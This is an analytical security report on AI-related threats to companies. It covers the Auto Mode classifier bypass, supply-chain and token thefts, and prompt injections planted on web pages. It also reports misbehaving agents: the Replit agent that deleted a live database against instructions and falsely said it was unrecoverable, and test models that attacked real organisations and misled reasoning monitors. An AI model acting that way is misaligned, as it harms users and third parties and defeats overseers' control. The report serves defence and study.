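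In a few runs, Claude detected a problem and tried to stop the malicious program, but Auto Mode's classifier blocked the command, even though it had allowed the steps that started the program. One plausible reason is that the classifier judges actions mainly by how destructive they look. Unpacking an archive and running a short decoder look harmless, but forcibly stopping a program looks destructive.

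Rehberger calls his attack an indirect prompt injection. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, a note on Rehberger's post, Willison (2026) at first did the same, but later agreed with a reader that the attack does not fit the classic pattern, because the model never followed a malicious instruction from the website. Willison calls it a "confused environment attack". The distinction matters because a filter that searches web pages for malicious instructions would miss an attack that only sets up the environment so that a series of reasonable steps causes harm.

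Rehberger reported the attack to Anthropic, which told him that Auto Mode was working as designed. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* quotes his paraphrase of the company's position, that Auto Mode is "a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee". Anthropic also said in its announcement that Auto Mode does not eliminate risk, and recommended that people review high-stakes changes themselves. By that definition, the company had no vulnerability to fix, and customers have to add the missing protection. Anthropic's experiment suggests that automatic checks may still be better than a tired developer who approves everything, but neither reliably stops an attacker who studies the product.

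Rehberger and Willison recommend running such agents in a sandbox with restricted network access, and keeping passwords, access keys and personal files out of it. In a well-configured sandbox, the malicious file would still have run, but it would have had little to steal and could not have contacted the attacker's server.

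## Attacks and failures recorded in real deployments

Criminals have stolen data and credentials from many companies through AI products. In the best-documented cases, they stole access keys, tampered with software packages or exploited ordinary coding mistakes rather than tricking a model. These methods may be easier to document than tricking a model, because they leave records that investigators know how to read. A company might never learn that a sentence planted in an email changed what its assistant did.

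### A malicious version of LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a free Python package that lets a program call more than 100 models from different makers in the same way. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions on PyPI, the public registry where most Python developers get their packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the added code searched a computer for passwords, cloud credentials and environment variables (settings that often contain access keys), then sent what it found to a server whose name resembled LiteLLM's.

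The attack started with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers ran on their own code. Akamai and JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* describe the early steps. An ordinary security control could have stopped the attack at each of these steps.

| Where | What happened | Control that could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Trivy | Attackers stole an access token and used it three weeks later | Cancelling the token within those three weeks |
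| LiteLLM's build system | It always downloaded the newest Trivy, and so ran a malicious version that stole LiteLLM's credentials | Fixing the exact version and checking that the file had not changed |
| PyPI | Attackers used the stolen credentials to upload packages directly, bypassing LiteLLM's release process | Publishing credentials that expire within minutes |
| Customers | Their computers installed the newest LiteLLM automatically | Fixing the version, or waiting a few days before installing a new one |

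A company that uses LiteLLM controls only the last row. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made installation, specified the version of every package it needed, and customers who ran it were unaffected. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) estimates that 40% to 50% of all LiteLLM installations at the time were set to fetch the latest version. It suggests a "cooldown", a setting that refuses any package published within a set period, such as the last three days. Three days would have been long enough in this case, because PyPI removed the malicious versions within three hours. A cooldown also delays urgent repairs, so PyPI advises companies to exempt security updates.

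LiteLLM says the danger lasted about 40 minutes, while PyPI, which runs the registry, measured 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to removal and counted more than 119,000 downloads in that time. The number of victims differs from the number of downloads, because one company's automated systems can download the same package hundreds of times a day.

The Record reported that Mercor, a start-up that supplies AI companies with contractors to train and evaluate models, confirmed a security incident tied to LiteLLM. Mercor described itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026). Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports a class action lawsuit affecting more than 40,000 people.

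The amount of data stolen is less clear. The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed as much as four terabytes, including source code and database records, according to Fortune (2026), whereas The Record mentions a claim of hundreds of gigabytes. Extortionists have a reason to exaggerate, but the group did publish samples. The loss of a major customer is also real harm, however much data was taken.

### Flaws and malicious plug-ins in agent tools

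Flowise is a free tool for building LLM applications by dragging boxes around a screen. One box has a field for the settings that connect the application to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. According to GCVE (2025), a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, version 3.0.5 ran any code typed into this field. The flaw, CVE-2025-59528, is similar to SQL injection and, like it, has a complete fix.

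Flowise released that fix in September 2025. SecurityWeek reports that the security company VulnCheck later saw the first attempts to exploit the flaw. Security Affairs' *Attackers exploit critical Flowise flaw CVE-2025-59528 for remote code execution* adds that they came from a single internet address, and that VulnCheck found 12,000 to 15,000 copies of Flowise on the public internet. Some of those copies may already have had the fix. The evidence shows attempted attacks but does not identify a company that lost anything. Installing the update would have stopped the attack, and keeping Flowise off the public internet would have kept strangers from reaching it.

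Updating a plug-in can introduce malicious code. In September 2025, Koi Security described postmark-mcp, a connector that let agents send email through the email service Postmark. It worked normally for 15 versions. Then its developer, who had no connection with Postmark, added a line that secretly copied every outgoing email to an outside address. Limiting which servers the agent could contact would not have helped, because the copies left through the same email service as the genuine messages. A company that stayed on an earlier version and read the changes before updating would have been safe.

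A security team can install fixes for known flaws immediately and hold other updates until someone has checked them. This policy would suit both Flowise, whose users needed to update quickly, and postmark-mcp, whose users needed to wait.

### Access tokens stolen from AI suppliers

When a company connects an AI product to its email or customer records, it usually grants the product an OAuth token, a digital key that lets one service use another without a password. Anyone who steals the token can usually do whatever the product could.

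Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites, and many connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers used stolen tokens belonging to Drift customers to copy large amounts of Salesforce data between 8 and 18 August 2025, then searched it for passwords and keys to other systems. Drift's owner, Salesloft, later traced the attack to a break-in at its GitHub account between March and June that year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*. From there the attackers reached Drift's cloud servers and took the tokens. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

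Cloudflare (2025), an internet company that was one of the victims, published an unusually detailed account. An intruder first used the stolen token on 12 August and spent several days studying how Cloudflare's support records were organised. On 17 August, the intruder copied the text of the support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the record of the copying job. Salesloft cancelled the tokens on 20 August but did not notify Cloudflare until 23 August.

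Some customers had put keys in support tickets, though Cloudflare had never asked them to. The company searched the stolen text, found 104 access tokens for its own services and replaced them all. It saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

Perfect resistance to prompt injection would have made no difference in the Drift attack, because the intruder did not need to manipulate the model. Narrower permissions probably would have made a difference. A website chat agent has to create records of new enquiries, but it seems to have no need to export every support case. Cloudflare also recommends accepting a supplier's token only from known internet addresses. That rule should have blocked the intruder, who connected from rented servers.

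Key rotation, or replacing keys on a schedule, is a weaker defense in this case. Cloudflare now rotates the keys for these connections every week, but the theft came only five days after the intruder's first login. Rotation also does little while the thief can still collect each new token from the supplier.

A similar attack in 2026 began with Context.ai, an AI product that an employee of Vercel had chosen to use. Vercel (2026), which hosts websites and applications for other companies, says that attackers broke into Context.ai, took over the employee's Google work account, and moved from there into Vercel's own systems. They read environment variables, which can include passwords and access keys, belonging to a limited number of customers. Vercel told those customers to replace any exposed passwords and keys. Someone then offered the stolen data for sale at $2 million, according to The Hacker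 News (2026).

Context.ai said that Vercel was not its customer and that the employee had granted "Allow All" permissions. An administrator can prevent this by requiring approval before any outside application connects to a work account. Vercel also lets customers mark a variable as sensitive so that nobody can read it back, and the attackers read only variables without that mark.

### Stolen model access

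Developers often store a model provider's key in an environment variable. A thief who uses the key gets free computing while the owner pays, a form of unbounded consumption. The LiteLLM and Vercel attacks both exposed the places where developers keep such keys. In its account of the Vercel breach, Trend Micro mentions a single-source report of a leaked OpenAI key, but a leaked key may never be used.

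In a lawsuit that became public in January 2025, Microsoft accused a group of stealing keys from paying customers of its Azure OpenAI service and selling access to people who wanted to generate harmful images. In May 2024, the security company Sysdig described attackers who used stolen cloud credentials to reach hosted models, and named the practice "LLMjacking". Sysdig estimated that such an attack could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day, a worst case that assumes the attacker uses as much as the account allows.

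Published prices are enough to work out a more modest example. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. Suppose a thief has the kitchen shop's key and sends one request per second, each with 10,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output:

Cost per request = 10,000 × $5/1,000,000 + 2,000 × $25/1,000,000 = $0.05 + $0.05 = $0.10

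If the thief starts at 6 p.m. on Friday and the staff notice at 9 a.m. on Monday, the script will have sent 226,800 requests over 63 hours, and the shop will owe $22,680. A thief who resells access to many people could send far more than one request per second, up to the provider's limit for the account.

A spending cap of $500 a day would stop the thief after 5,000 requests, or about 83 minutes. The theft would then cost the shop at most $2,000, because the weekend touches four calendar days. But the shop's own assistant uses the same key, so it would also stop working each day once the thief reached the cap. A separate key and cap for each application would limit that damage. Monthly key rotation would probably not have helped that weekend, though it would make a key useless to a thief who found it in an old file.

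### Planted instructions on live web pages

Researchers have found many indirect prompt injections on public websites, but finding one does not prove that it caused harm. An investigator also needs evidence that an agent read the text, followed it and had the tools to do damage.

Google published the broadest search for prompt injection on the public web in April 2026. It used Common Crawl, a public archive that saves 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. A program first searched for typical phrases, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. Google then used its Gemini model to assess whether each passage fitted the rest of the page, and people checked the results. These extra steps were needed because most of the phrase matches came from articles and research papers about prompt injection. For example, an article on such attacks by Unit 42, a security research group, includes the line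 "Do not follow the commands below", apparently meant for AI systems that read the page.

Most of the genuine injections fell into a few groups:

- pranks, such as hidden text telling an assistant to change its tone;
- requests to add certain context to a summary;
- attempts to make assistants recommend a particular business;
- attempts to keep AI agents away, including one that lured them to a page that never finished loading.

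A few aimed to steal data, and some told the agent to delete all the files on its user's computer. Google thought these unlikely to work, and saw no significant use of the advanced methods researchers published in 2025. But it found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. The archive leaves out most social media, and a search for familiar phrases misses injections that are worded differently, so the real number of injections is higher by an unknown amount.

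Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two criminal campaigns, discovered by the security company Zscaler, that planted instructions for AI agents on websites. One site posed as software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. The attackers hid the instructions from human visitors and pushed both sites up the search results so that agents were more likely to find them. Unit 42 reports an injection aimed at AI systems that check advertisements, which targets the company doing the checking rather than a person browsing the web.

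These campaigns show that criminals think the method is worth trying, but a live scam page doesn't prove that any payment went through. Most of the injections Google found were of low quality, which suggests that few attackers were making reliable money from them in early 2026. That could change quickly, since Google expects attacks to become more numerous and sophisticated.

Narrow permissions would prevent most of the harm these texts are meant to cause. The security company Forcepoint found ten injections with goals such as fraud, data destruction and the theft of access keys. Its researcher Mayur Sewani told Infosecurity Magazine in *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* that "a browser AI that can only summarize is low-risk". Permissions help less when a page contains instructions to recommend a bad supplier, because the user may have asked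 the assistant to recommend suppliers.

### Deleted data and invented facts

Companies have also suffered losses with no attacker involved. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. The agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, even though he had told it to make no more changes without permission. The agent then reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin was able to restore it.

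Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company was separating customers' development databases from their live ones. This separation is standard practice in software development and would have prevented the deletion whatever the agent did. The only barrier had been an instruction in the context window. The agent's false report could have done more damage than the deletion if Lemkin had believed it and abandoned the data.

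In other cases, people believed what a model produced. In June 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca* for a filing that cited court decisions invented by ChatGPT. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real and accepted its answer. In October 2025, the Associated Press reported that the consultancy Deloitte would partly refund the Australian government for a 440,000-dollar report that contained invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte had used an OpenAI model to prepare the report.

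The remedy for these wrong citations is to look up each reference in a source independent of the model, which takes a few minutes per reference. Key rotation and narrow permissions would not have prevented the errors, because nobody gained unauthorized access. Security teams may never hear of such cases, since a wrong citation looks like a problem for whoever signed the document.

### Test agents that broke into real companies

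In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during security tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which each model had to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The models were told they had no internet access, but the test environment, which an outside partner had built, was connected by mistake.

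Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three incidents in July. In September, Anthropic added a fourth and a fuller analysis.

| Model | How it reached a real organisation | What it did there |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It attacked outside systems after failing to abort its task | Broke in; Anthropic has analysed this case only briefly |
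| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company had the same name as the fictional target | Took credentials, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a malicious package on PyPI, and 15 real systems ran it | Stole a security company's credentials and used them to enter a database |
| Internal research model | It scanned about 9,000 targets after failing to reach the intended one | Broke into one company's application, then stopped |

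Anthropic believes none of this would have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. Checking the connection before each test would have revealed the mistake. According to the July report, a clear list of permitted targets would probably have helped too.

The affected organisations also had security weaknesses. The models got in using basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords and pages that required no login, and SQL injection. The security company's scanner installed new Python packages to check them for malware, and the code it ran could access usable credentials. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by July had not noticed the intrusions themselves.

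In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had been told that everything was simulated. By September, it had rerun parts of the tests with altered evidence and concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Mythos 5 still attacked when the researchers made it clearer that its surroundings were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model had stopped in the original run but continued in most reruns.

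Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because they accepted the model's false claim that the environment was simulated. Monitors that check actions as they happen did better, and the ones in Claude Code's Auto Mode would have blocked two of the three main incidents.

Anthropic had switched off the safeguards it ships with its products and told the models to carry out an attack, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often an office assistant would break into another company. But they show that one wrong setting can turn a test into an incident, and a company that tests its own agents can make the same mistake.

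Isolation can also fail. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. They escaped by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, which no software update could have fixed in advance. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that in a separate UK government test, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after the testers had deliberately given it access. When a test allows internet access, the useful controls are a network-enforced list of permitted targets and a person or program that watches the agent's actions and can stop it.

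## Company data in employees' AI tools

CISOs often say in surveys that they worry about shadow AI, the use of AI tools that the company has not approved or cannot see. Approved tools can also expose company data.

### How the data leaves

The simplest way for employees to send company data to an AI tool is to paste it in. A developer at the kitchen shop might paste in broken code and ask for a fix, forgetting that the code contains the database password. Uploading a file usually sends more data, because a spreadsheet includes every column, even those irrelevant to the question.

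The risk also depends on which account the developer uses. If the developer logs in with a personal email address, the shop cannot read or delete the conversation, and the developer keeps it after leaving the job.

Some AI tools collect data that nobody chose to send. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* warns that AI browser extensions often record what the user is viewing, which can include a company's internal pages. NetSec.News' *Shadow AI-Linked Data Breaches Increase Costs and Insider Incident Losses* lists AI notetakers among the causes of insider incidents, because they put summaries of sensitive discussions outside the company. A supplier who joins a video call can bring a notetaker even if the company has banned its own staff from using one.

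### Approved assistants and over-shared files

An approved assistant can expose data inside the company. Products such as Microsoft 365 Copilot search with the employee's access rights, which are often broader than anyone intended.

Suppose the shop's personnel manager once saved a salary spreadsheet in a folder open to all staff, and nobody noticed for years. Then an employee asks the assistant what a warehouse manager earns, and the retrieval step finds the spreadsheet. The assistant worked within the permissions it was given, but the folder should not have been open to all staff.

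To prevent this, the shop has to correct the permissions, or keep sensitive folders out of the assistant's search until it has. Either step also limits what an attack like EchoLeak could steal through an employee's account. Banning public chatbots or negotiating a better contract with the assistant's supplier would not solve the problem.

An assistant that is allowed to change files could also copy the salaries into a document that customers can see. In a survey of 1,253 security professionals, Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026) found that 53% of organisations let AI tools write to their collaboration software and 40% to email.

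### Consumer terms and business terms

Many free AI services state that they may train models on what users type, according to Campus Technology's *Study* (2025). Paid personal subscriptions may also allow this. ChatGPT Plus, for example, comes under OpenAI's consumer terms, which allow training unless the user switches it off, while OpenAI's business terms rule it out by default. Anthropic makes a similar distinction, and since 2025 it has asked consumers whether it may train on their chats, which it keeps for up to five years if they agree.

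Business accounts usually also let the company control how long the provider keeps data, and come with a contract covering personal information. SC Media's *Almost a quarter of the files workers upload to AI* adds that these accounts often give security teams logs of what employees did, whereas the teams can't see what employees do in personal accounts.

A provider that promises not to train on data may still store it, and deleting a chat does not always remove it. For several months in 2025, a US court order in a lawsuit by the *New York Times* required OpenAI to keep chats that consumers had deleted. The order exempted ChatGPT Enterprise.

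If a provider trains a model on a document that an employee pasted once, a stranger is unlikely to be able to extract it, because extraction depends heavily on how often the text is repeated in the training data. But a thief who obtains the employee's chatbot password can read the chat history.

### Why pasting is not yet a breach

Verizon defines a breach as an incident with confirmed disclosure of data to an unauthorised party, "not just potential exposure". By that standard, a customer list that an employee pastes into an AI tool is an exposure. It becomes a breach if, for example, an intruder reads it in the employee's account.

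The AI provider could itself count as an unauthorised party, so the boundary is less clear than the definition suggests. Verizon says that an employee who emails company data to a personal account to work from home has caused a breach. Pasting the same data into a personal chatbot account looks very similar, but Verizon calls it possible exposure. European data protection law can be stricter, because it treats unauthorised disclosure of personal data as a breach whether or not anyone misuses the data. The shop would therefore need legal advice about the customer list even if nothing further happened.

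Samsung became the standard example of employees leaking company data through an AI tool in 2023. Its semiconductor division let engineers use ChatGPT in March, and within about three weeks the South Korean magazine *Economist* reported three leaks. Two employees had pasted in source code to have it fixed or improved, and a third had submitted a meeting transcript to get minutes. There is no public evidence that a competitor obtained any of this data.

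Samsung first limited the length of employees' prompts. In May 2023, Bloomberg reported that the company had temporarily banned generative AI tools on its own devices and networks, partly because it could not easily retrieve or delete data on outside servers. When Samsung announced its own model, Gauss, that November, employees were already using it as an alternative.

### What the usage records show

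Security companies can observe employees' AI use through software installed on networks and browsers. Their records are better evidence than surveys in one respect, because they don't depend on employees admitting what they do. But the companies that publish these records also sell protection against the problem.

| Publisher | Whose use it observed | What it sells | Employees using AI | Personal accounts |
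|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | Corporate devices covered by its data contributors, 2025 | Network and security services | 45%, at least once every 15 days | 67% of AI users |
| Netskope | Its own customers, October 2024 to October 2025 | Software that monitors and blocks web and cloud traffic | 15% a month in the average organisation | 47% of AI users |
| Harmonic Security | US and UK companies with its browser extension, 2025 | Controls on data sent to AI tools | No figure | 12% of data exposures, July to September |

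Verizon sets a stricter threshold for regular use than Netskope, yet reports a share three times as high. The two probably observed different kinds of companies or counted different tools. The 12% in Harmonic Security's *Over a Quarter (26%) of Uploads to GenAI Tools Contain Sensitive Data* is a share of exposures, while the other two figures are shares of people. Someone who uses a personal account only to plan a holiday counts towards those two figures but not towards the 12%.

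Use is growing quickly. Verizon's figure for the share of regular users was 15% a year earlier. Verizon also found that more than 15% of users in the average company had unauthorised AI browser extensions.

Most of what employees send to AI tools is not sensitive. Axios' *Workers are spilling secrets to chatbots* (2025) reports that Harmonic examined a million prompts and 20,000 files between April and June 2025 and found sensitive information in 4.4% of the prompts and 22% of the files. A file was five times as likely to be sensitive as a prompt, but employees sent so many more prompts that about ten times as many sensitive prompts as sensitive files went out. In the next quarter, the share of files containing sensitive information rose to 26.4%.

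Monitoring software catches source code more often than any other kind of data. Netskope found it in 42% of the policy violations involving AI tools, ahead of regulated data, such as health and financial records, at 32% and intellectual property at 16%. Verizon also ranks source code first by a large margin, followed by images and structured data. This lead may be partly due to how the software works, since it can recognise code or a card number by its pattern but may miss a confidential plan written in ordinary sentences.

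Netskope counted an average of 223 violations a month per organisation, twice as many as a year earlier. The number of prompts grew sixfold, so violations per prompt fell by about two-thirds. Netskope suspects that many leaks go undetected, since half of organisations have no enforceable data protection policy for AI tools. Undetected leaks would explain a low count, but they would explain the falling rate only if detection got worse or the growth came mainly from companies that do not check. The rate may also have fallen because newer users ask more routine questions.

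### What shadow AI adds to the cost of a breach

IBM's 2026 study of breach costs covers 602 organisations that suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. Shadow AI was involved in 43% of security incidents, up from 20% in the previous edition, according to Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026). Breaches involving shadow AI cost an average of $5.39 million, up from $4.63 million. About half of the shadow AI incidents led to data loss or compromise, and about one in five led to a regulatory fine.

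IBM (2026) puts the average cost of all breaches at $4.99 million, so those involving shadow AI cost $400,000 more than average. The same subtraction for 2025, when the overall average was $4.44 million, gives $190,000. IBM's best-known figure, $670,000, is larger because it compares breach costs at organisations with high levels of shadow AI to costs at those with little or none. It comes from the 2025 study of about 600 organisations (IBM, 2025).

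None of these differences proves that shadow AI caused the extra cost. Suppose that a breach costs a large company $6 million and a small one $4 million, and that shadow AI adds nothing to either. Large companies have more employees to try unapproved tools, so suppose they make up two-thirds of the heavy users and one-third of the rest:

Heavy users: ⅔ × $6m + ⅓ × $4m = $5.33m

Others: ⅓ × $6m + ⅔ × $4m = $4.67m

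The difference is about $670,000, even though shadow AI has no effect in this example. Generally weak security could produce the same pattern, because a company that cannot see which tools its staff use may also take longer to notice an intruder. Thorough investigations could also produce it, because they find more shadow AI and cost more.

Emerging Europe describes other limits of the study. The sample was not random, the organisations reported on themselves, and the costs were extrapolated rather than taken from financial records. Each edition covers different organisations, so the rise from 20% to 43% does not track the same companies over time. Because every organisation in the study had suffered a breach, the results cannot show whether shadow AI makes a breach more likely. IBM also sells the kind of security products that its findings support.

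Another widely quoted IBM figure is about attacks on companies' AI systems, not employees pasting data into chatbots. In the 2025 study, 97% of organisations with a breach of an AI model or application lacked proper access controls on their AI systems, and in 2026 the share was 92%. But only 40% of all breached organisations in 2026 applied access controls to their AI models and data. That leaves roughly 60% without them, so missing controls were common even where nobody had attacked the AI. The gap between 92% and 60% is consistent with access controls helping, but it is much less striking than the headline figure.

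### Blocking tools or supplying one

Netskope reports that 90% of organisations block at least some AI tools, and it considers these blocks very effective. The number of tools it tracks grew fivefold in a year, to more than 1,600, while the number used in the average organisation rose only from six to eight. This is weak evidence that blocking works, because most people might have ignored the other tools anyway.

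Blocking obscure tools also leaves most of the known exposure in place. *What 22 Million Enterprise AI Prompts Reveal About Shadow AI in 2025* (Harmonic Security, 2026) attributes 92.6% of sensitive data exposure to six applications. *ChatGPT drives bulk of enterprise generative AI data risk* (Watson, 2026) reports that ChatGPT alone accounted for 71.2%. To prevent most of this exposure by blocking tools, a company would have to block the ones its employees most want to use.

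Security professionals often warn that banning AI tools leads employees to use them secretly. Good evidence for this is scarce, though it is plausible because employees can use private phones that the company does not monitor. Cybersecurity Insiders makes the claim about AI agents, noting that 10% of organisations prohibit them while 23% report unapproved use. But both figures come from a single question to which each respondent apparently chose one answer, so the organisations reporting unapproved use are not the ones with bans.

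The best before-and-after evidence on supplying a tool comes from Netskope's customers.

| Share of AI users with | A year earlier | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A personal account | 78% | 47% |
| A company-managed account | 25% | 62% |
| Both | 4% | 9% |

Netskope takes the rise in the last row as a sign that approved tools still lack convenience or features. But far more people now have a managed account, and the share of them who also use a personal one hardly changed, from about 16% (4 out of 25) to about 15% (9 out of 62). Most employees with a managed account seem to use only that account, at least on the devices that Netskope can observe.

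Total exposure may still have grown, because the number of AI users in the average organisation tripled over the same year. An organisation that started with 100 AI users would have ended with about 300, and its personal-account users would have risen from 78 to about 141, even though their share fell. The figures also have no comparison group, and companies that bought managed accounts may have tightened their blocks at the same time.

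A company can both supply a managed account and block personal accounts on the same service if its software can tell them apart. Only 12% of the professionals in the Cybersecurity Insiders survey said their tools could do so reliably, and 42% said their tools could only allow or block a whole application. At those companies, approving ChatGPT for work also allows employees to use it through their personal accounts.

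## Expert votes and incident records as ways to rank threats

Tests, demonstrations, incident reports and usage records measure different things, so a CISO cannot add them up to decide which threat to deal with first. OWASP's Top 10 provides a ready-made ranking. For earlier editions, OWASP relied on practitioners' votes about which risks matter most. For the August 2026 edition, it also counted incident records, and for some risks the count and the vote gave very different results.

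### How OWASP made the 2026 list

OWASP collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. According to ReversingLabs, a software security company, OWASP then built classifiers, programs that sort each record into a category. About 86% of the records (6,639) had enough detail to sort. The expert vote made up 75% of the final ranking and the records 25%.

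Steve Wilson, who founded the project, told ReversingLabs that this was the first time in three years that it had enough data to influence the list. The project leads still chose to give the vote 75% of the weight and the incident records 25%, because they did not want "one noisy year of data" to overturn practitioners' judgement, as Help Net Security quotes them. They considered 25% enough to move a risk by a tier when the vote and the records differed sharply.

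The 1,075 records that the classifiers could not sort may differ from the rest. A report that a chatbot gave wrong advice usually contains enough detail to file it under misinformation, but a report of stolen data may lack the details needed to sort it by cause, such as how the thief got in.

### What moved, and why

The table uses the 2025 positions that Citadelo lists.

| 2026 | Risk | 2025 | What explains its position |
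|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | First in the vote, outside the top ten in the records |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | Vote and records agree |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | Vote and records agree |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | Excessive agency overtook it |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Excessive agency overtook it |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | Practitioners worry more about costs |
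| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | Near the bottom of the vote, near the top of the records |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7, as system prompt leakage | Unbounded consumption and misinformation overtook it |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | Unbounded consumption and misinformation overtook it |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | Fell, although OWASP widened its scope |

Excessive agency, unbounded consumption, misinformation and improper output handling moved relative to the other six risks, which stayed in the same order as in 2025. So supply chain's drop from third to fourth, for example, doesn't show that practitioners take it less seriously.

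Unbounded consumption climbed furthest, and Help Net Security attributes its rise to the expert vote. Misinformation climbed because of incident records, which OWASP had not used before. The new method alone could have produced that rise, so it is poor evidence that misinformation got worse between the two editions.

Improper output handling fell furthest, but a ranking shows only the order of risks, not their size. Advait Patel, a cloud security engineer who created another OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that it dropped because the risks above it had become more urgent, not because it had become safer. A company that looked only at the top five risks would miss this weakness, which EchoLeak, GrafanaGhost and the attack on Claude Code's Auto Mode all depended on.

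The vote and the records agree most closely on data disclosure and excessive agency. Citadelo reports that OWASP has the most confidence in its ranking of data disclosure. Michael Bargury of Zenity, which sells security for agents, said in OWASP's September 2026 announcement that the agreement is clearest for excessive agency and shows companies where to start.

The two sources are not independent, which makes their agreement less reassuring. Practitioners read about incidents before they vote, so a few widely reported failures can raise a risk in both rankings. Data disclosure is also such a broad category that it would rank near the top of almost any count, since a stolen password, an over-shared folder and a planted email can all end in leaked data.

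Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, questions the high rank of excessive agency. He told ReversingLabs that an AI system needs agency to find and repair its own security gaps, so restricting it could make it less secure. This is an argument against restricting agency, but it doesn't show that agents with too much power cause less damage than the ranking implies.

### How much the weights matter

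Suppose risk A ranks first in an expert vote and twelfth in incident records, while risk B ranks tenth in the vote and second in the records. These numbers are invented, but they loosely resemble the positions of prompt injection and misinformation. A simple way to combine the rankings is to take a weighted average of each risk's two positions and rank the risk with the lowest average highest.

| Weight of vote and records | Risk A | Risk B | Leader |
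|---|---|---|---|
| 75% and 25% | 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 12 = 3.75 | 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8 | A |
| 50% and 50% | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 12 = 6.5 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 | B |

A and B switch order when the vote's weight falls below about 53%. A weight of 70% instead of 75% would not change their order, but weighting the two sources equally would reverse it.

A weighted average of ranks cannot easily explain why OWASP placed prompt injection first. Prompt injection was outside the top ten in the incident records, so it ranked eleventh there at best and would score at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. If data disclosure came second in both rankings, it would score 2 and take first place.

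OWASP may have averaged points instead of ranks, which would favour a risk that wins the vote by a wide margin. For example, suppose prompt injection had 100 points in the vote and none in the records, while data disclosure had 65 and 90. With the vote weighted at 75% and the records at 25%, prompt injection would win by 75 to 71.25. This would fit ReversingLabs' statement that the 75/25 balance determined every final position. But Invicti says prompt injection stayed first mainly because OWASP believes good defences keep it out of the records. If that belief influenced the ranking, whether prompt injection should be first depends partly on whether the belief is true.

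### Two kinds of record in one count

OWASP and much of the press coverage call all 7,714 records "incidents", but a vulnerability database has one entry for each flaw, whether or not anyone has exploited it. An AI-harm database usually has one entry for each reported event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did.

EchoLeak has an entry in the CVE vulnerability catalogue even though Microsoft knew of no victims. The Flowise flaw also has one entry, and would still have only one if criminals used it against a thousand companies. The lawyers' use of invented court decisions in *Mata v. Avianca* belongs in an AI-harm database but would not get a CVE number, because there was no software flaw to patch.

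The ranking can therefore depend on the mix of sources. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 30% of the entries in a vulnerability database concern the supply chain and 2% concern misinformation, while in an AI-harm database the shares are 2% and 50%.

| Entries combined | Supply chain | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 vulnerabilities and 1,000 harms | 1,220 | 580 |
| 2,000 vulnerabilities and 3,000 harms | 660 | 1,540 |

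The top-ranked threat changes even though neither database has changed. Invicti calls the low vote for misinformation a gap "in the dangerous direction" and suggests that even seventh place is too low. Practitioners may underestimate how often a wrong answer now leads to a wrong action. But misinformation is also the kind of failure an AI-harm database can record most easily, because wrong answers are visible and journalists can report them. Ranking threats separately for each kind of database would show how much of misinformation's high position comes from this ease of recording.

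A count also doesn't reflect the size of each loss. The Drift token thefts and the fine in *Mata v. Avianca* could each count as one event, despite the vast difference in scale. The same event can appear in several databases, so *genai incidents*, a public dataset that combines AI-harm databases with the US National Vulnerability Database, has to merge duplicate entries.

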